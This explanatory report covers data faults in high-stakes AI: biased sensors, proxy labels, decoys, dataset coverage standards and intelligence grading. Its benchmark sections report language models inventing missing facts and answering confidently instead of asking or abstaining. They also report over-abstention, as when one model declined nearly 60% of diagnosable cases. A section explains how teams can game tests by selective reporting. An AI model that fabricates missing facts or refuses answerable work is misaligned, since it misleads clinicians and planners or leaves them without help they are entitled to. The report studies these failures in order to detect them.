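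*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) compared oximeter readings of oxygen saturation with arterial blood tests taken within ten minutes of them. Some readings of 92% to 96%, which many doctors would find reassuring, came from patients whose true saturation was below 88%. At the University of Michigan's hospital, this happened in 11.7% of such readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. Among intensive-care patients at 178 other hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

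About one in six of the Michigan patients was Black. If Black patients also accounted for about one in six readings, the overall rate of such misses would be about 5%, close enough to the white patients' rate to hide most of the problem.

A model that takes in oxygen readings can't recover the true values from them. Retraining on more records of the same kind won't help, because a patient with a true value of 87% appears in those records at 94%. Developers need direct measurements for comparison, and hospitals usually have those only for patients sick enough to need an arterial blood test. The 2020 study had the same limit, and it used patients' reported race instead of measured skin tone.

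The US Food and Drug Administration warned about the problem in February 2021 and consulted expert panels in 2022 and 2024. Its 2013 guidance had asked manufacturers to test an oximeter on at least ten people, at least two of them with dark skin. In January 2025 the agency proposed raising the number to 150 or more, spread across a ten-shade scale of skin tones. Such guidance is for manufacturers seeking clearance for a device, so it does little about the oximeters already in hospitals.

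### Proxy labels

Developers often want to predict something that nobody recorded, such as how ill a patient is, so they train the model on related data that they do have. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a program of this kind in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. US health systems used the program to choose patients for extra care, but it predicted patients' future medical costs rather than how ill they were.

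One healthcare algorithm scored patients by their predicted costs, but less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. As a result, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. Removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to an estimated 46.5%.

The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. A developer who checked only the accuracy of those predictions would have found nothing wrong.

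### Feedback from earlier decisions

The records a model learns from also reflect earlier human decisions. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe a pneumonia model that learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked. A hospital that used the model to decide who could go home would have discharged patients whose risk was low only because of that treatment.

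Decisions can also keep outcomes out of the records. For example, a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026, *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*). Suppose 1,000 people apply. The bank approves 700, of whom 665 repay, and refuses 300, of whom 200 would have repaid. The bank can see that 95% of its approvals were right, but it cannot see that only 76.5% of all its decisions were right.

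Lee and colleagues point out that a bank has few records of groups that banks have long excluded, so its uncertainty counts against applicants from those groups. In their simulations, deliberately lending to some applicants the bank was uncertain about improved measures of fairness at no overall cost to the bank. They also warn that such experiments may be unjustifiable or illegal in fields like criminal justice and employment. A military force should not strike buildings at random to find a targeting model's errors, but it can inspect a random sample of the sites the model dismissed.

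### Decoys and false data

An opponent can cause many of these faults on purpose by building decoys, hiding real equipment or planting false reports. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) argues that the US military's usual scale of technical maturity doesn't account for this. The scale runs from basic principles to proven use in the field and ignores the quality of a system's data. A target-recognition system could therefore pass a demonstration in clear weather and fail in fog or against camouflage. The paper reports no new tests, but the gap it describes is plausible.

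Ordinary accuracy figures are especially weak evidence here because the opponent chooses the cases. Once a trick works, the opponent will repeat it, so decoys can make up a large share of what a detector flags, as school buses did in Trumbull's example.

More evidence of the same type doesn't help much, since ten photographs of a good decoy all show the same decoy. Fooling a different kind of sensor or an independent source at the same time is harder. Analysts should be most suspicious when strong evidence arrives through one channel and the others show nothing.

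### Language models and gaps in text

Missing information is harder to notice in text than in a table, where a missing lactate result leaves an empty cell. If a briefing omits the sentence about a hospital, the rest still reads smoothly, and a language model can write a fluent answer from it.

A missing entry is also ambiguous. If penicillin isn't on a patient's list of allergies, the patient may tolerate it, or nobody may have asked. The right answer is "no allergy" if the list is complete and "unknown" if it isn't. The three models tested in *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) did not reliably distinguish these cases. With a plain prompt, they tended to answer "no" when the evidence supported only "unknown". Clear rules about the task helped, but telling the models to abstain when unsure made them answer "unknown" too often when the list was complete.

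*ClosureBench* (2026) shows how an accuracy figure can conceal this weakness. It presents each scenario in three versions that differ in whether the information is assumed to be complete. Two fixed rules that involve no reasoning reached 70% and 90% overall accuracy, but neither answered all three versions of any core scenario correctly.

### WARBENCH

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how incomplete and conflicting information affects military advice. They prepared 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine models to write a plan for each. In one scenario, rebels hold a six-storey building that overlooks a government supply route. The building shares a courtyard with a maternity hospital sheltering over 800 people, and if it collapsed, the masonry would fall on the hospital's roof.

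Three of the models were leading commercial ones (OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro). Three were large models that anyone can download (DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B and Llama 4 Maverick), and three were small enough to run on a laptop (Phi-3 Mini, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B). Each plan earned up to ten points for its choice of targets, use of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops, and the researchers converted this score to a scale from 0 to 1.

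The researchers simulated missing intelligence by deleting 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the sentences, removing the same ones for every model. They simulated contradictory intelligence by replacing the same shares of the tactical facts with conflicting reports from sources that seemed credible.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on the complete scenarios, 0.84. Its score fell to 0.82 with 20% of the information missing, 0.74 with 40% missing and 0.52 with 60% missing. With 40% of the information contradictory, it scored 0.48, a drop of 0.36, compared with a drop of 0.10 when the same share was missing. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 0.17 on the complete scenarios to 0.06 with 40% contradictory information.

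That comparison is imperfect because replacing a fact removes true information as well as adding false information. A planner who can't tell which report is right may have no way to find the original best plan.

The models' answers are more worrying than the totals. Li and colleagues found that when much of the context was missing, models generally worked with what was left instead of becoming cautious or asking for more information. For example, they compared troop numbers when the sentences on terrain and nearby civilians were gone. Given conflicting reports, they tended to follow one and ignore the other. These observations come from reading the answers rather than from counts.

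The scoring also discourages caution, because it gives no points for waiting or asking questions, and the prompt requires a detailed plan. A model that insisted on locating the civilians first would score badly, even if a good officer would also have insisted on it. There are no scores from human planners for comparison, and their scores would surely drop too if 60% of a briefing were missing.

All three models that graded the plans (GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2) were also among the nine tested. The researchers compared model graders with human experts on 27 scenarios, but they report accuracy only for spotting legal violations, not for judging tactics. The gap in results between missing and contradictory information is probably too large for the grading alone to explain, but small differences between models deserve little weight.

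The researchers measured compliance with the law of war separately and only on complete scenarios, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92%. The results therefore don't show whether a model breaks that law more often when its input lacks the sentence about the hospital.

### Answering instead of asking

WARBENCH gave models little reason to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models abstain when they should. It combines 20 datasets that together contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one example, a dog owner has a prescription for 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model declined to give a definite answer.

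The evaluation covered 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Recall was almost perfect on one set of questions with no known answer and close to zero on a medical set. Larger Llama models did hardly any better than small ones.

Training models to reason step by step made them less likely to abstain when information was missing. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often invented the missing facts, and sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes the same gap between detecting missing information and abstaining.

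Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the cause is training that rewards correct final answers, but the effect is not inevitable. They found that a system prompt (a standing instruction) listing situations in which to hold back raised recall considerably. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a different reward can also improve abstention. In WARBENCH, reasoning raised legal compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average. The models in AbstentionBench are now old, and the small model that graded them matched human judgement only 88% of the time.

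The medical set with near-zero recall came from *MediQ* (2024), which tests whether models ask for missing facts. A model begins with only the patient's age, gender and main complaint, and can ask for the rest. In its tests, versions of Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 never asked when they had no explicit option to do so. When *MedClarify* (2026) hid one type of information at a time, such as laboratory results or medical history, Llama 3.3 70B's diagnoses became less accurate.

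### Medical tests from 2026

Newer models do request information, but they often stop too early. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases. Each case had three rounds, and the models had to request test results one at a time before choosing a diagnosis and treatment. Overall scores ranged from 40.2% for Llama 3.3 70B to 68.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

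On average, the models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, when genetic results that matter for treatment became available. Models that gathered more information also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69, though this may be partly because better models are better at both. The models' explanations gave little sign of the missing information. Of the explanations the researchers could assess, 91% met a proposed standard for high-quality clinical reasoning.

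*Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama et al., 2026) tested language models on 1,048 real notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital. Psychiatrists marked the point, if any, at which each note gave enough information for a diagnosis. The models saw the notes section by section. When the first section wasn't enough and nobody had invited the models to ask for more, GPT-5.4 did so in about a quarter of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 in over half, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in fewer than 10%.

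The models also received the full notes, with explicit permission to decline to give a diagnosis. Most still diagnosed more than 60% of the patients for whom the psychiatrists considered the information insufficient. Only about 9% of the notes were in that group, so a program that always gave a diagnosis would be justified in doing so about nine times in ten.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from medical exam questions. On one exam set, the five leading models they tested still chose an answer to between 55% and 81% of the altered questions. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowing When to Abstain* that adding an explicit option to abstain helped far more than using a larger model. But when Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) offered that option in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under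 Medical Uncertainty*, models rarely chose it, even when the researchers hid the question itself.

### Too much caution

A model can also withhold answers too often. In the psychiatric test, Mistral 3.1 gave fewer unjustified diagnoses than most models, but it also declined to diagnose nearly 60% of the cases that had enough information.

Missing information doesn't always affect a decision. Suppose a clinical score gives one point for each of five signs and recommends admission at three points. If the fifth result is missing, a patient who already has three signs should still be admitted, but the decision for a patient with two depends on that result. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) uses real clinical scores to test whether models can tell these cases apart. Recent models sometimes concluded too early and sometimes abstained needlessly, although they could explain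 the scoring rules correctly.

Counting how often a model abstains isn't enough to show whether it recognizes that the right answer is missing. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Each question appeared once with the right answer among the options and once without it, and the models could abstain both times. ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63% of questions when the right answer was present and 74% when it was missing. Removing the right answer raised abstention by an average of only about 5 percentage points across the eight models.

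Only ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed statistically significant increases, which were also the largest, at about 11 points each. This hints at some progress in the newest models. However, the test uses science questions, and it is reasonable for a model to abstain when it can't work out the answer, whether or not the answer is listed.

In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) let models choose between diagnosing, asking for one more fact and passing the patient to a doctor. Given the same 200 situations, Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra disagreed on the next step in 137. Qwen asked for another fact in half of the cases where it already had all the information. When Qwen could only diagnose or abstain, it made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. The extra options prevented 14 of the wrong diagnoses but also 43 of the correct ones.

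These situations came from 50 synthetic patients, and nobody had established which action was best in each. The same is true of most decisions outside a benchmark. The tests also don't quantify the harm of a wrong diagnosis or an hour's delay, so they can't show whether asking was worthwhile. They didn't measure what happened to patients, and they left out much of the surrounding system. A hospital's software might list overdue results, and a nurse might notice that something is wrong, or might trust the model and stop looking.

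They can still rule out the assumption that a capable model will flag when important information is missing. Until someone has tested a particular system on the kinds of gaps found in its own inputs, the people who deploy it should assume that it may not flag them.

### Tracing a symptom to its cause

A symptom can have several causes, so the table gives a likely one and a check that could confirm it.

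| Symptom | Likely input fault | Check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drops at a new site or after a change in testing policy | Values missing for a reason | Train a model that sees only which values are missing, and compare its accuracy with the full model's |
| One exact value appears far too often | Silent default | Count how many of those values came from a real measurement |
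| An object's label or predicted path keeps changing | Lost history, or a wrong assumption about unknown objects | Replay recorded data and compare predicted paths with actual ones |
| Errors become more common as records get older | Stale records | Compare a sample of entries with fresh observations |
| Average accuracy is good but one group has worse outcomes | Biased sensor | Compare readings with a direct measurement, separately for each group |
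| Predictions are accurate but help goes to the wrong people | Proxy label | Compare scores with the outcome that actually matters |
| The records show almost no mistakes among rejected cases | Feedback from earlier decisions | Follow up a random sample of rejected cases |
| Evidence is strong in one channel and absent from the others | Decoy or false data | Use a different kind of sensor or an unconnected source |
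| A language model gives a definite answer although a key fact is absent | Missing text that the model has guessed or read as "no" | Delete a key fact from a complete case and see whether the model notices |
| A language model's answer fits only one of two conflicting reports | Contradictory information | Supply each report alone and compare the answers |

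## Checking that training and test data cover the conditions of use

Developers can find many of the faults in that table before deployment by comparing their data with the conditions in which the system will work. They first write down the operating conditions, meaning the circumstances they intend the system to handle, and turn these into requirements for the data. Then they measure how well the data meet the requirements and list the gaps. For each gap, they can collect more data, restrict how people use the system, or accept the risk and explain why.

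If developers describe the operating conditions to match a dataset they already have, coverage will look excellent whatever the system encounters in use.

### The AMLAS method

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides AMLAS, the University of York's method for this work, into six stages, from deciding what the learned component must do to installing it in the finished machine. Each stage adds to a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

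Data management is the third stage in the guidance, so the team should already know how the component could contribute to an accident. For example, a car's software may have to place every pedestrian within 50 cm of their true position. A pedestrian covers many pixels, so someone has to decide which point counts as the position. The guidance suggests the part of the body nearest the road. Without such a rule, two careful labellers could mark positions that differ by most of the permitted 50 cm.

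AMLAS sorts data requirements under four criteria. Completeness here means coverage of the operating conditions, not the share of filled cells in a table.

| Criterion | Example of a requirement | Evidence that the data meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance: the data resemble the intended use | Images come from the height at which the camera will sit on the car | A comparison of where the data came from with where the system will work, such as differences in patients, policies and equipment between US and UK hospitals |
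| Completeness: the data span the operating conditions | Images from all times of day, in sun, under cloud, by headlight and by street light | A systematic search for combinations of conditions that have no samples |
| Accuracy: values and labels match the truth | Labellers mark the part of a pedestrian nearest the road | Agreement among several labellers, expert review of a random sample, and data from more than one source |
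| Balance: the data have a suitable distribution | Both sexes are adequately represented among the patients | Counts for each class and for features such as sex, weather or how much of an object is hidden |

The guidance illustrates a failure of balance with a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney injury. Men made up 93.6% of the patients in its training data, so good overall accuracy is little evidence of how well it works for women. But balance doesn't have to mean equal numbers. As the sepsis example showed, a training set that is half sick and half healthy distorts the scores unless someone corrects for it.

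Developers need three separate datasets. They build the model with development data and check their progress with internal test data. Once they think the model is ready, a separate team uses verification data to try to make it fail. This team looks for difficult combinations of conditions that the model is meant to handle, such as fog, rain and ice with another vehicle approaching on the wrong side of the road. The developers must not see these cases, because they could train the model to pass each one without fixing the wider weakness.

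The team also logs how it collected, cleaned and altered the data, and standard dataset documentation forms can help with this. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that good data make a safe model possible but don't guarantee one. Their guidance mainly concerns systems that learn from labelled examples before deployment and then stop learning. Teams using it set their own pass marks, so a team could follow every step and still approve a thin dataset with weak justification.

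### Failed sensors, contradictions and reference data

Banks and Ashmore (2019), in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, approach the problem from conventional aircraft software. Programmers of such software work from detailed written requirements, but in a learned system the training data take their place. Banks and Ashmore, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, therefore adapt the checks that aviation engineers make on written requirements and arrive at nine areas in which developers need confidence. The data should:

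- reflect the intent of the system's requirements
- be free of bias
- be sufficient in number and variety
- be correct in form and meaning
- cover faults as well as normal operation
- be consistent with each other
- conform to the applicable standards
- suit the computer on which the system will run
- be verifiable

Their fictional example is a drone that must detect when it has landed on rough ground, using accelerometers, a laser altimeter and an airspeed sensor. The training data should include landings where the altimeter wrongly reads 100 feet, because it is reasonable to expect one sensor to fail. They think it would be unreasonable to prepare for three failing at once.

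Consistency is harder to achieve, because a very smooth landing in wet conditions can produce almost the same readings as flight. Stray reflections interfere with the laser, and the accelerometers register little. More landings of the same kind won't separate the two cases, so the drone may need another sensor. Here the data are accurate and plentiful but still insufficient. Banks and Ashmore call their nine areas a bare minimum.

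The current edition of the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (version 4.0, February 2026) is broader, because it also covers reference data such as railway signal layouts and charts of underwater obstructions. The club is a professional network, and its guidance is voluntary. The guidance lists 24 properties that data may need, from accuracy and timeliness to being "just the right size", and users work out which properties would be dangerous to lose in their own system.

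To claim conformance, an organisation must link each risk to particular data, decide how rigorous the checks should be, and assess the effect of missing or hidden data. It must also identify any requirement it has not fully met and justify the shortfall. It must repeat this work whenever someone changes the data or puts them to a new use. For instance, a force that built a target database for long-range planning would have to reassess it before feeding it to a system that recommends strikes within minutes.

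### Measuring coverage

AMLAS gives the example of a program that recognises 43 kinds of road sign. If developers distinguish seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of concealment, there are 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. A systematic search might find that the data contain no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain in the early morning.

Developers can rarely cover every combination of conditions, so they commonly require only that every pair of conditions occur together at least once. In this example there are only 1,107 pairs, and one image covers six of them. This approach can miss a problem that appears only when three conditions coincide, such as a half-hidden sign in rain at night.

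Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, applied this measure to a program that marks railway track in images taken from the front of trains and trams. They trained it on 4,200 images and tested it on 1,000. Their chosen labels, such as road, fence and track types, allowed 714 pairs, and the dataset contained 712 (99.7%).

The test images included sun, rain and cloud, but no fog. The program's score measures how well the areas it marked overlap with the correct ones. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog to the same images, the score fell from 57.68% to 43.87%. Artificial sensor noise reduced it to below 5%. The 99.7% figure was correct for the labels on the list, which did not include fog.

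In their other test, a program that recognises stop signs missed 3.33% of them in the original images and 32.6% after the researchers added artificial snow. If it snowed during 5% of driving and these figures held, the overall miss rate would rise only to about 4.8%.

Sahu and Carlan also created images that triggered patterns of activity inside the network that the ordinary test images had not. The program missed 98.33% of the stop signs in these images, but it isn't clear that a real camera would produce them. The study is good evidence that these checks can find weak spots. Because it was small and used no real fog or snow, it is poor evidence of how often the programs would fail on a road or railway.

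### How many tests are enough

A pair of conditions counts as covered if it appears in a single image, which shows almost nothing about how often the system fails there. Suppose a system passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

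Zero failures in 30,000 tests give a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.01%. But if fog makes up 2% of those tests, only 600 took place in fog, and the bound for fog is about 0.5%, fifty times as high. Showing a rate below 0.01% in fog would take 30,000 tests in fog without a failure, or about 1.5 million tests in total if they were collected at random and fog still made up 2% of them. With one failure in n tests, the bound is about 4.7/n, so one failure in the 600 fog tests would raise the bound for fog to about 0.8%.

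The overall bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose the system never fails in clear weather and fails 0.5% of the time in fog. The same software then has an overall failure rate of 0.01% where fog makes up 2% of driving, but 0.1% on a coast where fog makes up 20%.

Most test sets also contain fewer independent tests than they appear to. At 30 frames a second, 30,000 frames are less than 17 minutes of video. If the frames come from 300 drives, and all the frames from one drive tend to pass or fail together, the number of independent tests is closer to 300 and the bound is about 1%.

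Testing alone can't establish the low failure rates required in aviation. Showing that a system fails less than once in a billion flight hours would take about 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Engineers therefore combine parts that fail independently, so that no single part has to be so reliable. AMLAS likewise allows a less demanding requirement for a learned component if a conventional one backs it up.

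Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% for each of the 16,856 road-sign combinations would take about 50 million tests without a failure. Developers therefore have to choose which conditions get their own bound. The best candidates are those where a mistake would do the most harm and those where they expect the system to perform worst. They can still estimate the overall failure rate by weighting the result for each condition by how often that condition occurs in use.

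### Label errors, leakage and selective reporting

These calculations assume that the test labels are right. If 1% of 30,000 labels are wrong, a perfect system will appear to fail about 300 times. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which three specialists labelled eye images by majority vote, then settled their disagreements through adjudication. The same model made 30% fewer errors with the adjudicated labels. A low failure rate is reliable only if someone examines every case where the system and the labels disagree, and a sample of the cases where they agree, in case both are wrong.

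Leakage occurs when information from the test set reaches the training process. Suppose a hospital has ten X-rays from each of 1,000 patients, and developers put a random 80% of the images in the training set. About 89% of the patients will have images in both sets, and almost every test image will show a patient who also appears in the training set. The model can then score well on the test by recognising a patient's old fracture instead of the disease. Developers can prevent this by assigning whole patients, drives or buildings to one set or the other. If the system is meant for new hospitals, they should keep all the data from at least one hospital out of the training set.

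Repeated testing causes a similar problem. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 tests without a failure. If developers build 20 equally poor versions that fail on different cases, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will pass every test, and they may report only that one. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) notes in its 2024 guidance that changing the data or the training after a test may invalidate the test set and require a new one.

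Teams can also remove failures after testing. Suppose 12 of 600 fog tests fail, and the team decides that the fog in those 12 images was too thick to count. The team can now report 588 tests without a failure and a bound of about 0.5%, although the system failed in 2% of the original tests. To prevent this, the team should define the thickest permitted fog in advance and report every run, every exclusion and the results for each condition.

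### When synthetic data help

Synthetic data can cover situations that are too dangerous to stage for real images, such as a small child in front of a fast car. Banks and Ashmore also expect it to be invaluable for teaching systems to cope with failed sensors. Developers can alter real examples, for instance by rotating an X-ray slightly, or create whole scenes in a simulator.

Both methods depend on assumptions about what matters. Artificial fog may fade distant objects realistically, but real fog also wets the lens and changes how other people drive. Banks and Ashmore warn that generating new landings from a limited set of real ones can amplify the bias in that set. Generating more examples also adds little independent evidence. If a team makes 100,000 variants of 50 real landings, the number of independent tests is still closer to 50, for which the bound is about 6%.

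If most of the dangerous scenes come from a simulator and most of the safe ones from real roads, the model may learn to recognise the simulator's visual quirks instead of the danger. A test set built in the same way won't reveal this.

AMLAS requires developers to identify the differences between simulation and reality and show that they don't affect safety. For simulated fog, developers can check this directly by collecting a modest number of real fog images and comparing the system's failure rates on real and simulated images. If the system fails on 2% of real images and 0.5% of simulated ones, the simulated fog is too easy.

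Synthetic data is easiest to justify for finding faults, because a team can check a simulated failure with a few real tests. A long run of simulated successes is much weaker evidence that the system is safe, because it is only as reliable as the simulator's representation of everything that could make the system fail.

### Restricting use or accepting the risk

If neither real nor synthetic data can fill a gap in coverage, the developers can narrow the operating conditions. Limiting the road-sign program to clear weather from mid-morning to late afternoon would cut the combinations from 16,856 to 1,032. Banks and Ashmore suggest that their drone could likewise avoid conditions missing from its training data until someone collects more data. A restriction works only if a person or a monitoring program detects when conditions leave the permitted range and the system can then respond safely.

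Developers can also accept a gap, but they need a safety reason for doing so. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian dataset with careful labels and many body poses but few kinds of crossing. A team that uses it may have to explain why those crossings are adequate for the roads where its cars will drive. The expense of getting other images is not enough, because it doesn't show that the car is safe without them. A better reason would be that a separate radar stops the car for any obstacle at a crossing, with test results to support it. A named person should approve the decision and set a date to review it.

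### What the standards require

None of the main standards specifies how much data is enough. ISO/IEC 5259, a series on data quality for machine learning in any industry, provides definitions, management procedures and measures, including ones for balance and representativeness. Organisations choose their own targets. The first four parts date from 2024 and a fifth, on governance, from 2025. Because the series is general, a company can conform to it without showing that a particular machine is safe.

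ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it derive dataset requirements from the vehicle's safety requirements and analyse how flaws in the data could cause dangerous behaviour. They then check the data against the dataset requirements and maintain the data after the vehicle is on sale. The document is a "publicly available specification", a provisional type that ISO must review within three years.

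European aviation guidance puts more weight on the declared operating conditions. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA expects developers to confirm that these conditions and the datasets are appropriate. It also expects them to test the system in difficult conditions within its range, such as fog and snow for a camera, and with inputs from outside that range. But *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) points out that developers get no further guidance on how to define the conditions. As the railway test shows, a condition that nobody lists will not appear in any coverage figure. Once the conditions are defined, developers can use a grid from MLEAP, a research project that EASA funded, to choose methods for checking completeness and representativeness.

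The aviation rules are also unfinished. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. A second proposal, due in 2026, was to apply them to each area of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). EASA (2026) did not list this second proposal among its recent work for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds other kinds of AI and more advanced automation, and took comments until August 12.

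The industry's own standard, ED-324, is late. In August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two bodies writing it, expected to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026. Medicine has a newer document, IEC's *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (2026), which covers labelling, bias, dataset versions and data-related risks to patients.

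A developer following ISO/IEC 5259 has to show that the data meet targets the organisation chose, while one following ISO/PAS 8800 has to show that flaws in the data won't make the vehicle dangerous. EASA asks for evidence that the data match a declared range of conditions and that the system copes near the edges of that range. None of these documents was written for weapons, and the AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

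### Scarce data in war

Armed forces have to make the same checks with much less suitable data. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) has sections on "data frugality" and deceiving models. It also recommends a managed move towards more assurance while systems are running, which makes sense if testing beforehand can't establish whether the data cover the conditions of use.

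Even a large set of images provides limited evidence about the next campaign if it comes from only a few past ones. Suppose a detector worked well on 30,000 images from ten past campaigns. If its success depends mainly on terrain, equipment and tactics that stay the same throughout a campaign, those images amount to about ten independent tests. The 95% upper bound on the chance that it fails in the next campaign is then about 26%. This bound assumes that the next campaign will resemble a random choice from the past ones. An adapting opponent will try to make it different, so the force has to keep testing.

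Sites that have changed from military to civilian use may be the most important examples to include, but they are probably rare in most collections, and old records may mislabel them. A force can test for such cases by finding former barracks that now house schools, clinics or homes and independently confirming their present use.

With synthetic data, developers can create terrain where no war has yet been fought, and add a new decoy to the training images within days of its first appearance. They can also ask a team to play the opponent and invent ways to fool the detector. But they can only simulate tricks that someone on their own side has thought of.

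Restricting a system's authorised use is safer when its output could lead to an attack. A commander might allow a detector to flag armoured vehicles in open desert by day, where it has a good test record, but not to classify buildings in a city. If the opponent moves into the city, analysts would have to identify targets there without the detector, which is slower, but the delay is easier to put right than a mistaken strike. The force can widen the permission as it gathers confirmed results from the current war, and withdraw it if the opponent's methods change.

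## Grading reports, databases and other sources

Claims about who uses a building often come from informants, intercepted phone calls or old database entries rather than from a detector. Developers can test a detector tens of thousands of times, but nobody can do that with an informant. Intelligence services instead grade each report on how reliable the source is and how likely the claim is to be true.

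### The Admiralty code

British naval intelligence devised the best-known grading system, the Admiralty code, during the Second World War, and NATO later adopted it. A grader gives each report a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility, and is supposed to choose the two independently. The letter definitions below are shortened from the NATO definitions that the researcher Valentina Dragos reproduces.

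| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: tried and trusted | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable: successful in the past, but some doubt remains in a particular case | 2 | Probably true: fits other reporting, but lacks independent confirmation |
| C | Fairly reliable: used occasionally, and deserves some confidence | 3 | Possibly true: conflicts with nothing known, but has little support |
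| D | Not usually reliable: wrong more often than not | 4 | Doubtful: tends to conflict with earlier reports |
| E | Unreliable: has proved unworthy of any confidence | 5 | Improbable: contradicts earlier reports or a well-established pattern |
| F | Cannot be judged: never used before | 6 | Cannot be judged: nothing to compare it with |

F and 6 mean that the grader can't judge, so they don't belong at the bottom of the scale. A new informant (F) may well be more reliable than one with a record of inventing things (E).

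### Grading one report

Suppose a driver delivers bread to a disused textile factory. On June 3 he reports that about 40 soldiers have moved into the east wing and that no civilians remain on the site.

The grader first splits the report into its two claims and asks how the driver knows each one. The driver was at the loading dock when he saw men in uniform. He did not see the rest of the site, so his claim about civilians is an inference.

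The letter comes from his record. Analysts could check eight of his nine earlier reports and found seven correct, which fits a B. The record is short, though, and seven out of eight is compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 47% to almost 100%.

The grader should choose the number by looking only at other evidence that bears on the claim, ignoring the letter. A satellite image from June 1 shows three army trucks at the gate. That fits the story about the soldiers but doesn't establish that they live there, so the first claim gets a 3 and the overall grade is B3. No other evidence bears on the second claim, so it gets B6. *Source Reliability*, a manual for cybersecurity analysts by anpa1200, counts a source's access as part of reliability, so a cautious grader might lower the letter for this claim too.

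On June 5 a drone crew that has never heard of the driver sees soldiers carrying bedding into the east wing. This raises the first claim to B1, but the second, that no civilians are present, is still B6. If a clerk files the whole report as B1, a reader may think the absence of civilians is confirmed, when the only evidence for it is a guess the driver made from a loading dock.

### What the experiments found

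The US Army tested the code in the 1960s and 1970s. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, describes a field exercise that Baker, McKendry and Mace studied. Of the rated reports, 87% had a letter and number at the same level, such as A1, B2 or C3, and 74% were rated B2.

Some matching is natural, because good sources usually provide true information. But a grade shared by three-quarters of reports does little to distinguish them. B2 is also a comfortable choice for graders, who can use it to recommend a report without seeming overconfident or careless.

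In a follow-up, officers on an intelligence course graded reports for which the instructors had set the correct grades. Their grades differed from the instructors' about one time in seven for the source and about half the time for the information. A flow chart of simple questions did not help them.

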